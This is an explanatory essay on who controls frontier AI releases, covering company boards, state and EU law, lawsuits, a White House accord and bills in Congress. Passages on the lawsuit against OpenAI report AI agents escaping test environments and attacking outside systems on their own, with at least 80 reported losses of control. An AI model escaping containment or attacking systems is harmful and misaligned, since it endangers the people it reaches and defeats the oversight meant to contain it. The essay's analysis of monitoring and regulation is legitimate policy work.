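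The study does not show that employee directors make a company's products safer. It did not measure accidents or harm to customers or the public, and most of the companies were small. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars even though employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. Those representatives may not have known about the cheating, but workers and shareholders both gain when a company sells more cars, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not represented on the board.

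Employees of AI companies have used their influence both to oppose a board's decision and to support work on ways to slow AI research. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board took Altman back. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories did not promise to stop work at their own companies. They are also probably more worried than their colleagues, so an election among all staff might produce a director who wants to release models sooner.

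The voting rules would matter a lot. *Shared Code* cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose employees hold shares with ten votes each and are likely to gain control of its board over time. Tying votes to shares gives the most power to the employees who own the most stock, and they also lose the most from a delayed release. One vote per employee, by secret ballot, would give a junior safety tester the same weight as an early engineer with $50 million in shares. The director would also need protection from being fired as an employee, or managers could retaliate after an unwelcome vote.

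### A week before a rival's launch

Suppose a company has just finished a model, and tests suggest it may help amateurs break into hospital networks. The safety staff want three more weeks to find out whether it does, but a rival will release a similar model in one week. The company's board has seven members, including one elected by employees and one appointed by a public body.

A director elected by employees may be the first to hear about a problem with a model, perhaps from a tester, and can judge whether staff are seriously worried or only being thorough. But many of her voters own shares in the company, and some have worked nights to finish the model before a rival does. She might ask for a board meeting, or she might decide that her colleagues want the launch.

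A director appointed to represent the public will probably learn about a model's safety tests from the board papers, if the chief executive puts the tests on the agenda. At most AI companies, executives can release a model without a board vote. A public director who has the results can ask what would happen to a hospital, for example, if the safety staff's concerns were right, and owns no shares that could lose value. The director can't make the results public without breaching a duty of confidentiality, and threatening to resign may be the strongest action a director can take alone.

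If the board does vote, the two of them need two more votes for a delay. They win four to three if the other five directors split three to two in favour of launching, and lose four to three if the split is four to one. One outside director can therefore decide a close vote but has little effect when a large majority of the board wants to launch. The fund directors in Sanders's bill might hold half the seats, which would make a delay much easier to win.

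They could not arrange for the rival to wait as well, even if the fund also had directors there, because the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors. That rule protects customers from a cartel, but it also prevents the joint delay that would help the hospitals most. An exception for serious safety risks, with published reasons, would fix this.

A citizens' assembly could not gather its members by Friday. A year earlier, though, it could have set a rule that models with this ability go only to hospitals and other defenders for the first 60 days. The company could then give the model to hospitals and let the staff finish their tests before releasing it to the public. If the rule bound neither company, the rival could still launch to everyone on Friday, and the two outside directors would have to persuade their colleagues to follow the rule even if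 the rival did not.

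## Control through governments and courts

A law could make both companies in that example hold their models back until the hospitals were ready. No board can do this, because directors have power only over their own company. Johannes Himmelreich and Dario Amodei both prefer regulation by elected governments to changing who sits on company boards. Whether regulation works depends on what governments can do about a particular release and what they want to do.

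### An order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Amazon, a partner of Anthropic, had told the government that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order four days later. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases, according to Reuters'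 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

So the government can already recall a model within hours, without any new AI law. But Anthropic wrote that the order gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Export controls are also an odd way to recall a dangerous model, because they restrict foreigners. A company that could check its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, including criminals.

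Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed another that promised a voluntary approach instead. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model does. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the text expressly rules out a compulsory licence. The earlier order only provided for officials to examine a model and discuss who should get it first, but that month the government stopped two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third, GPT-5.6.

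OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Both companies have a stake in the rules, but the complaint about process is a good one. If officials can block a model without publishing a reason, the public can't tell whether they acted to protect people or to favour a competitor.

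### Disclosure in California, recall in Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). They normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a very small amount for a company that raises billions of dollars.

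SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and must report those concerns to directors at least once a quarter. This should make directors less dependent on the chief executive for information than OpenAI's board was in 2023. A quarterly report could still come too late, since OpenAI's first warning signs came only about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

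The law requires disclosure to the state and the public but gives neither the power to stop a release. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks. If so, governments have agreed on the power to be informed, which is the weakest of the four powers.

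Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before a launch, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $30 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $900 million.

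The Commission's power covers only the European market. If it ordered a recall, the model could stay on sale in California, and somebody there could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. The threat of a recall might still persuade a company to fix the model everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs money.

### What attorneys general can do in court

Attorneys general have had more influence over OpenAI than over its rivals because part of OpenAI is a charity. In September 2025, while reviewing its restructuring, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings wrote to the company about suicides linked to ChatGPT and demanded better protection for children. "We leave it to them for the how," Bonta said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). The memorandum that followed gives both offices a continuing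 role. Neither office has similar leverage over Google or Meta, which have no charitable owner.

Bonta can sue any company that breaks California's general laws, and on 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint mainly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and that it misled the public about how carefully it ran those tests. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

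If Bonta wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which might delay later releases. That would not help Hugging Face, because the lawsuit came four months after the break-in. Lawsuits protect the public mainly by making executives afraid of being sued.

California has had trouble even finding out what happened. Attorney General Rob Bonta counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. In his complaint, he accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This is one side's account, but if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get the records, a citizens' panel that relies on a company's goodwill should expect to see less.

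### Directors who fail to watch for danger

Shareholders can sue directors for ignoring a danger to their company. The rule comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to prove more than carelessness, and the judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

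For more than 20 years such lawsuits nearly always failed. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers had not told the board about alarming test results. The court held that a company that makes only ice cream must have some system for telling its board whether the ice cream is safe.

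Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their case go ahead, because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and allegedly failed to treat the first crash as a warning. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own lawsuits.

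An AI company's board would be unwise to have no system for hearing about dangerous models, because directors have a legal duty to monitor such risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, which probably satisfy the basic requirement. But directors breach this duty by failing to monitor, not by making a bad decision. A board could still read an alarming report, discuss it for an hour and approve the launch, and a shareholder who sued would have little chance of winning unless the directors had acted in bad faith or broken the law.

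The duty also protects the company more than the public because shareholders must show harm to the company. If a model helped thieves rob a hospital and the developer's business did not suffer, its shareholders would have nothing to recover. The hospital could not sue under this duty unless it owned shares. In Delaware even small shareholders can sue, and these now include the public investors in Anthropic. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas lets listed companies block such lawsuits by anyone with less than 3 per cent of the shares.

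### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. Microsoft was not among the six. The one-page document sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
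2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates. The internal teams and outside auditors should be in place by 31 December. The board committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for internal controls are also due, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

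The accord gives directors more information, which OpenAI's board badly needed in July 2026. But it does not give the auditor or the government a veto over a release. It also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. At Meta and SpaceX, the members of the independent committee would owe their seats to the founder they are supposed to check.

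Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord could still acquire some legal force. California's lawsuit treats OpenAI's public statements about its testing as promises to consumers, and a prosecutor could treat the accord the same way if a company signed it and then ignored it.

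### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals that would turn some of this into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Power over a release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
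|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Mainly informs the government, which can stop a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan's revision does not yet have the support of her original Republican co-author |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Stops every advanced model until the regulator approves it | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
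| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can stop an unacceptably dangerous one | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

Under the MONITOR Act, a slow regulator delays a release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the release goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. An overworked agency would therefore be a problem for companies under the MONITOR Act and for the public under the FRONTIER Act.

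The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, even if the company never released the resulting model. This matters because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would probably not have covered it. The bill applies to systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

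Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed combining government control with changes to company boards. Under her National AI Charter Act, AI companies would need a public charter, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Each board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is still an outline, not a bill.

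None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

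### Slow laws and companies that write them

Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who wrote much of the package, called the process "frustratingly slow" in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in March 2027, most of its provisions would not apply to companies until September 2028. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months.

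Legislators can avoid part of this delay by setting the procedure in law and letting an agency update the technical thresholds. They can also have the emergency powers take effect early, as the SAFE AI Act does. The delay is therefore a stronger reason to leave today's tests out of a statute than to have no statute at all.

Companies also try to write the rules themselves. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such a law would probably have prevented the order that took Fable 5 offline.

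A hearing before a judge is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, and it also suits Anthropic. The threshold is harder to defend, since a model likely to kill 40 people would fall below it. But lobbying is a weak reason to leave these decisions with company boards, because the industry does not need to lobby its own boards. Opponents of a bill can at least read it and propose amendments. Legislators now have some reason to listen to those opponents, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

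### Missing experts and licensed private regulators

A regulator also needs people who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that mandatory federal tests before release would constrain companies only as far as the government's testing centre, CAISI, had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors.

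The 737 MAX supports the worry that a licence offers less protection when the licensing agency lacks the expertise to judge what it approves. Boeing needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before the aircraft could carry passengers. The agency granted it after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and without fully understanding the software that later caused the crashes.

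Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body would license several private organisations to set safety standards and check developers. A developer could choose one and, if it met the standards, would get a certificate protecting it from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The public body would review the private regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that was too lax.

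Private organisations can pay specialists more than a government agency can, and they can change a test without waiting for Congress. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, but "a competitive market of independent verifiers" can. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both use independent organisations of this kind.

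The regulators would have an incentive to please the companies they regulate, because they would compete for their business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many that later failed. The threat of losing their licences would help keep regulators strict, but the public body would need its own experts to notice when one had become too lenient. Assigning regulators to companies at random would remove the incentive to please them, but also the competition that Ball wants.

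Ball's plan would not give anyone a firm veto either. Because it is voluntary, a company could still release its model without a certificate and risk being sued. The public would also lose some of its right to sue. A hospital, for example, could no longer sue a certified developer whose customer had used a model to attack it. The hospital could presumably still sue if the model had attacked on its own, as OpenAI's agents did, because the plan protects developers only when customers misuse their models.

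### When the government wants fewer limits

Giving governments more power over AI makes the public safer only if they use that power to protect people. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Edwards, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*, 2026). He withdrew an earlier version of his June order on testing amid concerns that it could make American companies less competitive (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The White House became more interested in safety after Anthropic announced in April 2026 what its Mythos model could do, and it could lose interest again.

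Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a government demanding less restraint than a company wanted. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling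 still stood in mid-November.

This case is awkward for people who want elected governments in charge, because the elected government wanted fewer limits than the private company did. One can reply that a private company should not decide how a country defends itself, and that voters who dislike the Pentagon's policy can elect somebody else. That argument is strong for weapons but weaker for the surveillance of Americans, because people who fear that the government is watching them may be less willing to organise against it.

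The dispute concerned how a customer may use a model, but it also affects release decisions. A board that wants to withhold a model from the military now has to consider that the government may treat the refusal as a security threat. Three months before the appeals court's ruling, the same government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline for being too dangerous. In both cases, officials acted without an AI-specific statute defining when a company may refuse or when the government may intervene.

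Congress could at least decide how the military may use AI. In June 2026, Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, which would set rules for using AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, including a clear chain of command (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). If it passed, the limits on the military's use of Claude would no longer depend on what Anthropic's founders could negotiate with the Pentagon.
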